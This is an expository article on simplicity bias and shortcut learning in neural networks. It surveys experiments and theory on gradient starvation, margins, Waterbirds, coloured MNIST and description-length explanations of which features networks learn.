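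The starting weights did affect the result. In a test with a clean linear feature, Shah and colleagues started training from blends of a random network and one that already used slabs. When the slab network made up at most half of the blend, the trained network used only the linear feature. When it made up more, the trained network still relied partly on slabs, but it used the linear feature as well, even when training started from the slab network alone. Shah and colleagues also caution that their search over SGD settings does not rule out the possibility that some setting would work.

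### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this preference for a stripped-down dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab and $d-2$ coordinates of pure noise:

$$x_1=y,\qquad x_2=\tfrac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon,\qquad x_3,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\varepsilon$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The slab coordinate $x_2$ is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1 for positive ones, so it too determines the label. The network has $k$ ReLU units,

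$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_{ij}x_i\Big)$$

with each $v_j$ fixed at $+1/\sqrt k$ or $-1/\sqrt k$. Training adjusts only the $w_{ij}$, from small random values, using the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. Given enough examples and a suitable step size, the theorem says that after a number of steps that doesn't grow with $d$, with high probability, the network misclassifies very few new examples and its weights satisfy

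$$|w_{1j}|=\frac{2}{\sqrt k}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big),\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant. In words, every unit's weight on the linear coordinate is larger than its weight on the slab by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$ or more, and the slab weights barely move from where they started.

The first step of training shows why. The update to a unit's weight on coordinate $i$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_i$ over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear coordinate, this product is always 1. For the slab coordinate, it is 0 on negative examples and +1 or −1 equally often on positive ones, so its average is close to 0 unless the unit already responds differently to the two sides of the slab, which it hardly does at small random weights.

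Both features predict the label perfectly in this dataset, so the theorem doesn't cover the noisy case. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* extends the result to any number of non-linear features, provided that all features are independent given the label. In the limit of infinite width and under some technical conditions, the classifier with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights uses only the linear coordinate.

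### Gradient starvation

The theorem explains why the linear feature comes first. An explanation of why the others may never follow is gradient starvation, a term that Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* and that Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed in *Gradient Starvation*. It concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If the network's output is a score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the predicted label, the loss on an example and the size of its gradient with respect to the score are

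$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \Big|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\Big|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},\qquad m=y f(x)$$

The gradient equals the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at the start, when the score is 0, and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct label, regardless of which feature produced that confidence. Once a fast feature has made the network confident about an example, that example has little further effect on any weight, including the weights that would pick up a slower feature.

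A model learns a larger feature faster, because the feature's size multiplies both the update to its weight and the effect of that weight on the score. Suppose that two features predict the label perfectly, with $x_1=3y$ and $x_2=y$ on every example, and that the model is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 0 and a step size of 0.01. After $n$ steps, the total score for the correct label, $m=yf(x)$, follows $m+e^m\approx 1+0.1n$, and nine tenths of it comes from $x_1$. If the model has only $x_2$, the total follows $m+e^m\approx 1+0.01n$.

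| Steps | Score from fast feature | Score from slow feature | Score from slow feature, trained alone | Gradient left per example in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 8.29 | 0.92 | 6.90 | 0.0001 |

After 10,000 steps, a model trained on both features together assigns a probability of only 67% to the right label when given the slow feature alone. A model trained only on the slow feature assigns 99%. Training on both features for ten times as long adds only 0.23 to the slow feature's score. In this small model, at least, starvation drastically slows the learning of the slow feature but doesn't stop it completely.

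Pezeshki and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. Under the fixed-$K$ approximation, with two features that overlap slightly across the examples, they prove that the stronger feature starves the weaker.

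The same effect also appears in a two-dimensional example. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two interlocking groups of points, using both horizontal and vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network learned to separate them almost entirely by horizontal position, with a boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a change of optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

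A feature's frequency, as well as its size, can determine whether a network learns it first. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider one feature that appears in every example of a class and another that appears in only a tenth of them, both absent from the other class. They prove that when the trained network classifies an example containing only the common feature with 99.99% confidence, its confidence on an example containing only the rare feature is at most 72%. They also trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened every dog and darkened every cat. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones.

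### Why the ambiguous examples did not bring in the slabs

Gradient starvation alone explains the experiments with perfect features better than it explains the one with the noisy feature. An ambiguous example has a linear value near zero, so a network that relies on the linear feature gives it a score near zero, and the example's gradient stays at about 0.5. As the gradients from the clear examples shrink, nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the 4,000 ambiguous ones. Every slab classifies all of them correctly, so learning one would have lowered the loss.

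Memorisation can use up that remaining gradient. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect in a linear model. A core feature always matches the label, and an easier feature matches it in 90% of the training examples. One version of the data also adds different random noise to each example. Without the noise, the model first relies on the easier feature, then shifts to the core feature to correct the exceptions, and then classifies new examples well. With the noise, the model uses it to memorise the exceptions, so the training loss falls to zero and the model never shifts to the core feature.

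Shah's dataset has no such noise coordinates, but its 49 slab values are enough to identify each example and could have served the same purpose. The network also had to learn about the slabs from 4,000 ambiguous examples instead of all 40,000, and 4,000 may have been too few to favour the general rule over memorisation.

One result in Shah and colleagues' appendix does not fit this account well. With weight decay stronger than in the main search, the networks could no longer memorise, and their accuracy was still only 95% on both training and test data after ten million updates. Bayat's linear model used the better feature when it could not memorise, but Shah's networks did not. Perhaps the penalty on the larger weights that slabs need outweighed the improvement in fit, or perhaps the gradient towards the slabs was too weak for training to find them. Either way, the networks learned a function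 with clearly lower training accuracy than another in the class, so the shortfall no longer comes from a choice between functions that fit the training data equally well. It counts as optimisation error if the standard is training loss alone, but perhaps not if the standard includes the penalty.

The noisy result also depends on what "simple" means. The linear feature has fewer pieces, but a description of the training labels based on it must also record the labels of the 4,000 ambiguous examples, at about one bit each. A slab needs five more cuts, which take 160 bits at 32 bits per cut, and leaves no exceptions. A slab therefore gives a shorter total description of this dataset than the linear feature does. Training favoured the feature that was simplest on its own, even though its exceptions made the whole solution complicated.

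### Digits above, vehicles below

To test whether the preference extends to images, Shah and colleagues combined handwritten digits from MNIST with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In the resulting dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, each image in one class has a zero above a car, and each image in the other has a one above a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class.

Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digits. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles had no effect. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too difficult for such networks to learn.

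Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed the task so that the digit alone no longer determined the label. Each digit appeared with two kinds of photograph, and the photograph decided the label. A one, for example, came with either a car or a cat. The network learned to use the photographs, scoring 93.65 on a measure of how consistently it used them to choose between the two labels a digit allowed (0 is chance and 100 is perfect). The digit still took priority, however. When Du paired a one with a dog, which never happened in training, the network nearly always answered "cat".

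In Du's task, a network that used only the digit would have to guess between two labels and would get half of the answers wrong. Networks trained on that task learned the complex feature. In Shah's task, a network that used only the noisy linear feature would get 5% wrong, and the trained networks memorised training examples. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that how much error the simple feature leaves matters, not only whether it leaves any.

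### Blocking the digits

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to MNIST-CIFAR with a method for forcing a network to look elsewhere. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a table of weights $W$ as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the output it produces, and $\sigma_i$ says how strongly the layer responds to it. Yunis trained a four-layer network to convergence, stored the three strongest input directions of each layer as the columns of a matrix $\tilde V$, and started again from new random weights. In the new round, every gradient lost its component along the stored directions,

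$$\nabla W\leftarrow\nabla W\,(I-\tilde V\tilde V^{\top})$$

and Yunis removed the same component from the weights. Each further round added three more directions per layer to the list.

To measure what each network used, Yunis replaced either the digit or the vehicle in each test image with one from the other class and kept the original label. In the first round, swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100%, and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. The two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits. In later rounds, the first layer picked up increasingly fine detail in the digits, and eventually in the vehicles. The error after swapping vehicles rose from near zero to more than 60%, so the networks' answers now matched the vehicle more often than the digit. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but validation error, measured on new,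 unswapped images, climbed.

A second measurement gave weaker support. Yunis trained a simple classifier to tell cars from trucks using the values in the networks' middle layers. Its accuracy was 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late rounds, with a spread of 3.9 points in the late result. So even networks whose answers didn't depend on the vehicles carried some information about them.

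Two alternatives failed to make the networks use the vehicles. One treated each layer's weights as one long list of numbers when removing the used directions. In so many dimensions, a network can satisfy that restriction without learning anything new. The other was Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strengths of the directions within each update. Muon's failure is somewhat surprising, because Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that it learns features together, whereas SGD learns them one by one. A possible reason is that noise from small batches can restore the strongest-first order in Muon, as *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports.

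Yunis's method did not carry over to larger networks trained on a broad collection of photographs. Features from networks trained in successive rounds gave 30.4% accuracy on a new task, compared with 29.8% for features from networks that differed only in their random starts. Yunis suspects that the later networks rediscovered the same features in rearranged form.

### Whether ignoring the vehicles was a loss

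Ignoring the vehicles did not lower in-distribution accuracy, since Shah's networks scored 100% from the digits alone. Yunis's networks did worse on new images as they came to use the vehicles more, but that rise in error overstates the harm from using them, because the later networks had also lost their best directions for reading digits. A network free to use both halves could match the digit-only network on ordinary images but not beat it. On MNIST-CIFAR, then, several functions tie for the best in-distribution accuracy in their class, whereas on the noisy slab data the networks' reliance on the simple feature lowered that accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

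The networks stop performing equally well when the data distribution shifts. If the digits swap between classes, a network that reads only the digit gets nearly every image wrong, while one that reads only the vehicle is unaffected. If the vehicles swap instead, the digit reader stays right. Unlike the digit reader, a network that uses both features can at least become less confident when they disagree.

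Pezeshki and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary photographs, with no simple feature added by hand. To counter starvation, they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, so that no feature could make its predictions confident enough to drive the gradient to zero. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy barely changed, from 92.8% to 92.9%, but it rose from 30.1% to 67.7% on test images with small alterations chosen to mislead the network. They conjecture that starvation can help when training and test data come from the same source, because it keeps a network from fitting weak features present only by chance.

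## Backgrounds and textures: when is a shortcut a mistake?

In the MNIST-CIFAR images, either half was enough to identify the class. In ordinary photographs, the easiest clue is often the background, which usually but not always matches the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows on a beach. Such a network does badly by some measures and well by others, and for some data sources using the background is the best it could do.

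### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind have the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images for each combination of bird and background.

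| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

A rule that reads only the background gets 95% of these images right but misclassifies every bird in the two small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, starting from weights already trained on other photographs. They report two scores on new images. Average accuracy weights the four groups by their share of the training set, so it measures in-distribution performance. Worst-group accuracy is the score in whichever group the network handles worst, and is therefore the lowest score it could get if the mix of groups changed. They compared standard training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which uses the known groups and lowers the loss of the worst one instead of the average:

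$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$.

| Training | Worst group, training images | Average, new images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong weight decay | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, one pass through the data | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
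| Group DRO | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The network from standard training classified every training image correctly. It averaged 97.3% on new images, which beats the background rule, so it did learn something about birds. If its worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the data, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by only about half a point. With the same settings, group DRO matched standard training on training accuracy and average accuracy on new images, and beat it by 17 points on worst-group accuracy.

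The network trained for one pass behaved much like the background rule. Strong weight decay kept the standard network from fitting every image, but it could still keep the average loss low by fitting all but a few dozen unusual ones. When Sagawa and colleagues added a correction that favours small groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell to 93.7%.

A subgroup can end up with worse accuracy even without a misleading background. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The two groups were the same size, and group membership did not predict the label. The network eventually fitted both groups' training data perfectly, but the gap between their test accuracies was wider than when Bell and Sagun trained a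 separate network on each group.

### Rules that the training data cannot tell apart

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, but fails when conditions change in ways people would expect it to handle.

In one example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network could separate them by shape, by position or, because the moons are smaller, by the number of white pixels. A fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule. Which rule a network learns also depends on its architecture. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because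 it applies the same small filters all over the image.

The same problem arises in language models. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains models on tasks with a known recursive rule, where solving a problem requires first solving smaller versions of it. One kind of model writes out all its intermediate steps as one long text. The researchers built the training data so that something in this text, such as an earlier value the model could copy, always matched the answer. When they broke the match, the model's answers often still followed the planted signal, even though the model could represent the recursive rule. The signal and the rule gave the same answers in training, so relying on the signal hurt performance only under shift.

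*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes, however, that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Under Geirhos's definition, relying on a shortcut need not lower in-distribution accuracy. One of his examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the token carried information about patients at those hospitals, and a predictor that ignored it could have done worse there.

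Texture is another example. Geirhos and colleagues showed that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Because such pictures set shape against texture, the result may not show how much a network uses each in ordinary images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, while networks for satellite images rely more on texture and networks for medical images more on colour. A preference for texture is an in-distribution mistake only if another available rule would classify ordinary images better.

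### A shortcut that adds nothing

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study cases where a better rule certainly exists. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so someone who has identified the bird learns nothing more from the background. They built a linear task with the same property, much like the one in which Bayat and colleagues later studied memorisation. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input is

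$$x=(Bz,\ y,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_{d-2})$$

The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ in 90% of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. The second input is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label never changes. Here it always equals the label. The $\delta$ values are random noise. With $B=10$, the shortcut's values are ten times as large as the stable feature's.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, using gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. It classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

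On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time where it did not, which averages to about 84% over the original mix. Using the stable feature alone would have given 100%, and even the shortcut alone would have given 90%. The gap to best in class is about 16 points in-distribution, although almost no training loss remained. A preference for fewer linear pieces cannot explain this gap, because both features are linear.

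### Why large margins favour the shortcut

The explanation that Puli and colleagues give rests on margins. An example's margin is its score for the correct label, $m_i=y_if(x_i)$. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights can keep growing forever. At large margins, the total loss is approximately

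$$\sum_i e^{-m_i}$$

and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum. For weights of a given overall size, the lowest loss then comes from making the smallest margin as large as possible. This is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w\ \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^{\top}x_i\ge 1\ \text{for all } i$$

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on this kind of loss moves towards that solution, called the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier tends to use large features, because a small weight on a large feature produces the required margin.

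For example, suppose the shortcut has size 10 and the stable feature has size 1. The shortcut matches the label in every training example but one, and that exception also has a noise value of size 10 that no other example shares. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1 and the exception a margin of −1. A weight of 0.2 on the noise value then raises the exception's margin by 2, to the required 1.

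| Solution | Shortcut weight | Stable weight | Noise weight | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut, with the exception memorised | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Maximum margin | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.048 |

In the maximum-margin solution, the shortcut supplies 95% of an ordinary example's margin. A new exception lacks the memorised noise value, so the score for its correct label is about −0.9 and the model misclassifies it.

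Each further exception needs its own noise weight. Memorising $k$ of them while using the shortcut incurs a penalty of $0.01+0.04k$, which exceeds the penalty for using the stable feature at about 25 exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result for random noise. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and $B$ is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

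The theorem as stated doesn't specify the constants in these conditions, so it may not cover the experiment, which had about 100 exceptions and 298 noise inputs. By the small example's arithmetic, that much noise would favour the shortcut only up to about 74 exceptions. The example is much cruder than the theorem, but the mismatch suggests that learning speed mattered too. The shortcut's large values also make its weight grow faster, and gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly.

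### Making the margins equal

The stable feature has another property that could guide training towards it. A weight of $b$ on this feature alone gives every example exactly the same margin, $b$. Puli and colleagues prove that no other weights do this in their task when there are more examples than inputs. Any weight on the shortcut would separate the ordinary examples from the exceptions, and any weight on the noise would spread the margins out. (The small example is too small for this result to apply, and its maximum-margin solution gives every example a margin of 1.)

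They therefore tried losses that fall as the margin grows, but only up to a threshold, and then rise. One of these uses the output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced against gradient starvation:

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})+\lambda m^2$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. If the shortcut has pushed an ordinary example's margin up to 3, reducing the shortcut's weight now lowers the loss on that example. In the linear task, one of the new losses raised accuracy on the reversed data to nearly 100%.

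Puli and colleagues also tested four such losses on real data. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. "Tuned with groups" means they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.

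| Dataset | Standard, tuned with groups | Equal margins, tuned with groups | Standard, tuned without groups | Equal margins, tuned without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses helped on every dataset, but networks trained with the best of them still misclassified about a fifth of the worst Waterbirds group. Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the loss. On CelebA, changing the step size and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, which would fit their account, but their evidence is mainly the loss curves of two runs.

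### Shortcuts without the pursuit of margin

Squared loss can test this explanation because it is lowest when the margin is exactly 1, so it doesn't push margins upwards without limit. If maximizing margins were the only cause of shortcut learning, models trained on squared loss should not rely on shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that these models can still rely on them.

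Their theory covers linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. Examples with the shortcut form large clusters, and the exceptions form small ones. Directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues in the neural tangent kernel, so the network learns them first, for the same reason that it learns slow sine waves first. This alone would explain only the order of learning. Lim and colleagues also derive how much each direction contributes once squared-loss training has finished. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

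$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the examples around their centres. Take two clusters with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and with centres at distance 1 from zero. If $\sigma^2=1$, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster has about five times the influence of the small one. If $\sigma^2=0.01$, they are 0.99 and 0.91. With no spread at all, both are 1, and the imbalance disappears.

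Lim and colleagues also prove that as the output penalty becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared loss produces. Equalising the margins therefore doesn't remove this kind of reliance.

The two analyses are compatible. In Puli's task, the stable feature has no spread, so weighting it alone gives zero squared error. With more examples than inputs, no other solution does, so training with squared loss would have solved the task. Lim's clusters are noisy in every direction, and larger clusters then have more influence on the best compromise.

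The formula gives the linear function with the lowest expected squared loss on the data source, so by that measure a linear network that relies on the shortcut is already the best in its class. It may not have the best classification accuracy, because another boundary might make fewer errors despite a higher squared loss.

Lim and colleagues also measured how well different labels line up with the top eigenfunctions of the kernel in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. The labels that the shortcut predicts lined up better than the true labels. They caution that a cluster with a distant centre can have a large eigenvalue without having a large final influence.

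### Availability against predictivity

The factor $B$ in Puli's task makes the shortcut easier to use without making it more informative. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it.

The synthetic data has two hidden features, a core feature that alone predicts the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that is usually less reliable. The two are correlated even among examples with the same label. The features are multiplied by different factors and then mixed into 100 inputs. This rescaling makes the shortcut more available but doesn't change how well either feature predicts the label.

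The best possible classifier for these data does use the shortcut a little. With a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, it gives the shortcut about 0.4 times as much weight as the core feature and is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only the excess as bias:

$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

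Reliance is how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the core feature. A bias of zero means the network relies on the shortcut as much as the Bayes-optimal predictor does.

ReLU networks relied on the shortcut more than was optimal when it was right 85% of the time and its scaling factor was 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear networks showed relatively little bias. The effect also appeared in images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour carried one of the two features. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable clue.

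Hermann and colleagues derive the difference between linear and ReLU networks from the neural tangent kernel. In their approximation, a linear network with one hidden layer has no bias towards the more available feature, but a ReLU network always has one when the features are equally predictive. They assume that examples of the same class hardly vary. Lim and colleagues object that real data vary a great deal, and in their own formula the shortcut's advantage in linear networks disappears as the variation shrinks. Hermann and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that linear networks are free of shortcuts in general.

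On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched. The more often it matched, the better ResNet-18 did on birds with the expected background and the worse it did on the others. Both changes were much larger than they would be for a Bayes-optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on the mismatched images. So part of the background's influence came from its availability and exceeded what its predictivity justified.

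### Low frequencies in textured images

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) give evidence that shortcuts lower in-distribution accuracy on real images. They studied images in which fine patterns matter more than the outline of an object, such as pictures of fabrics, ground surfaces and tissue under a microscope. They split each picture into waves and removed the lowest-frequency ones, which carry features such as shading and camera effects. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures.

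Removing them raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. On the tissue pictures, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, it rose by only 0.6 points, not far above the variation between runs. When Şirin and colleagues added artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, the change raised accuracy by up to 40%.

Removing part of an image cannot add information about its label. A network that receives the whole image could filter out the low spatial frequencies in its early layers and then compute the same function as a network trained on the filtered images. If ResNet-50 can approximate such a filter well, the best ResNet-50 network scores at least 88% on the whole tissue images, and ordinary training falls at least 4 points short of that best network. Şirin and colleagues also rescaled each set of images after filtering,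 which enlarged the remaining fine detail and so made it more available in Hermann's sense.

Slow waves can be useful. Removing them lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1% on pictures of galaxies and satellite images of land, although it improved accuracy on altered images. The effect also varied between models pretrained on large collections of images. Removing slow waves raised the accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, by up to 1.5% on the ground surfaces, but sharply reduced that of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

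### Shortcuts that are optimal for the data

Let $s$ be the stable feature and $z$ the shortcut. The best in-distribution predictor has no need of the shortcut if

$$p(y\mid s,z)=p(y\mid s)$$

that is, if the shortcut gives no further information about the label once the stable feature is known. Puli's linear task satisfies this condition exactly, so the trained model's reliance on the shortcut was a mistake even by the standard of its own data source. The ink marks on skin lesions violate it, which is why relying on them was optimal at the clinic that supplied the photographs. With the stars and moons, position and shape each determine the label completely, so a predictor can use either without losing in-distribution accuracy.

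The condition is harder to apply when the network has to extract the stable feature itself. In Waterbirds, the bird's species determines the label, but the network receives only pixels. Suppose it can identify the kind of bird correctly 90% of the time, while the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and the two err independently. Then, as with the ink, the network does best by following the background. If it can learn to identify birds correctly 99% of the time, it should follow the bird instead. Whether the background is an optimal clue therefore depends on how well the architecture can learn to recognise birds from the available images, and more images could change the answer.

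## Coloured digits: shortcut use predicted by optimal compression

If the best feature to use depends on how many images are available, a shortcut could be sensible on a small dataset and a mistake on a large one. Marty and colleagues treat a trained network as the shortest description of its training labels and use this to predict which feature it will use at each dataset size. On images of coloured digits, their predictions came close to what real networks did. This is the clearest attempt so far to show that a network's choice of feature is rational given its data, but the argument depends heavily on how they measured description length.

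### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts labels from images, and then whatever information the model fails to supply. A label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin-flip guess costs one bit. The two-part description length of $N$ labels is

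$$J(p)=L(p)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that specify the model. The minimum description length principle recommends the model with the smallest total.

The first term stays fixed as the dataset grows, while the second grows on average as $Nh$, where $h$ is the model's expected cost per label. A simple model with costs $L_s$ and $h_s$ and a complex one with costs $L_c$ and $h_c$ therefore have equal totals at

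$$N^*=\frac{L_c-L_s}{h_s-h_c}$$

If the complex model takes 2,500 extra bits to describe and saves 0.25 bits per example, the switching point is 10,000 examples. With 4,000 examples it saves only 1,000 bits on the labels, which is less than its extra length. By this standard, relying on a shortcut after 4,000 examples is not a mistake, even if another network in the same class would do better on new data. Marty and colleagues take the same view of memorisation, which they call rational when there is too little data to justify any structured model.

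### Shape, colour and watermark

Each image in their benchmark shows a handwritten digit, and the label says whether the digit is 5 or more. The images come from two sources, called environments, and carry three features:

- Shape: the digit determines the label, except that the researchers flip a chosen share of the labels at random.
- Colour: in one environment, red digits have the label "5 or more" and green ones the label "below 5". In the other, the colours are reversed. Colour alone helps only if one environment supplies more of the images.
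- Watermark: the right-hand column of 32 pixels holds a random pattern from a list that belongs to the environment. The pattern reveals the environment, and the environment and the colour together give the label exactly, even when it was flipped.

Scenario A has no watermarks or flipped labels, and one environment supplies three quarters of the images. Colour predicts 75% of the labels correctly, and shape predicts all of them. In scenario B, the environments are equally common, 15% of the labels are flipped, and each environment has 50 watermark patterns. Colour alone does not help predict the label, shape is right 85% of the time, and colour combined with the watermark is always right.

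Marty and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on datasets of many sizes. They shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The observed switching point is the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature starts to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across configurations with different noise levels and numbers of watermark patterns, observed and predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line of equality. Networks switched to shape at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable, because lower reliability raises $h_s$. Adding watermark patterns raises $L_c$, so networks needed more data before they switched away from shape.

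The networks switched features more gradually than the theory predicts. Around the switching point they used both features, whereas the ideal compressor drops one and adopts the other at a single dataset size. Marty and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their candidate models each use separate features, some of them perfectly predictive, but real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact, and the best compressor might blend them. They also tested only small networks and toy images, because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

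### Why more data can reduce robustness

In scenario A, more data moves the network from a shortcut to the robust feature, shape. In scenario B, more data moves it away from shape, because a more complicated rule fits the training environments better. Together, the two switches imply a range of dataset sizes in which the network relies on shape.

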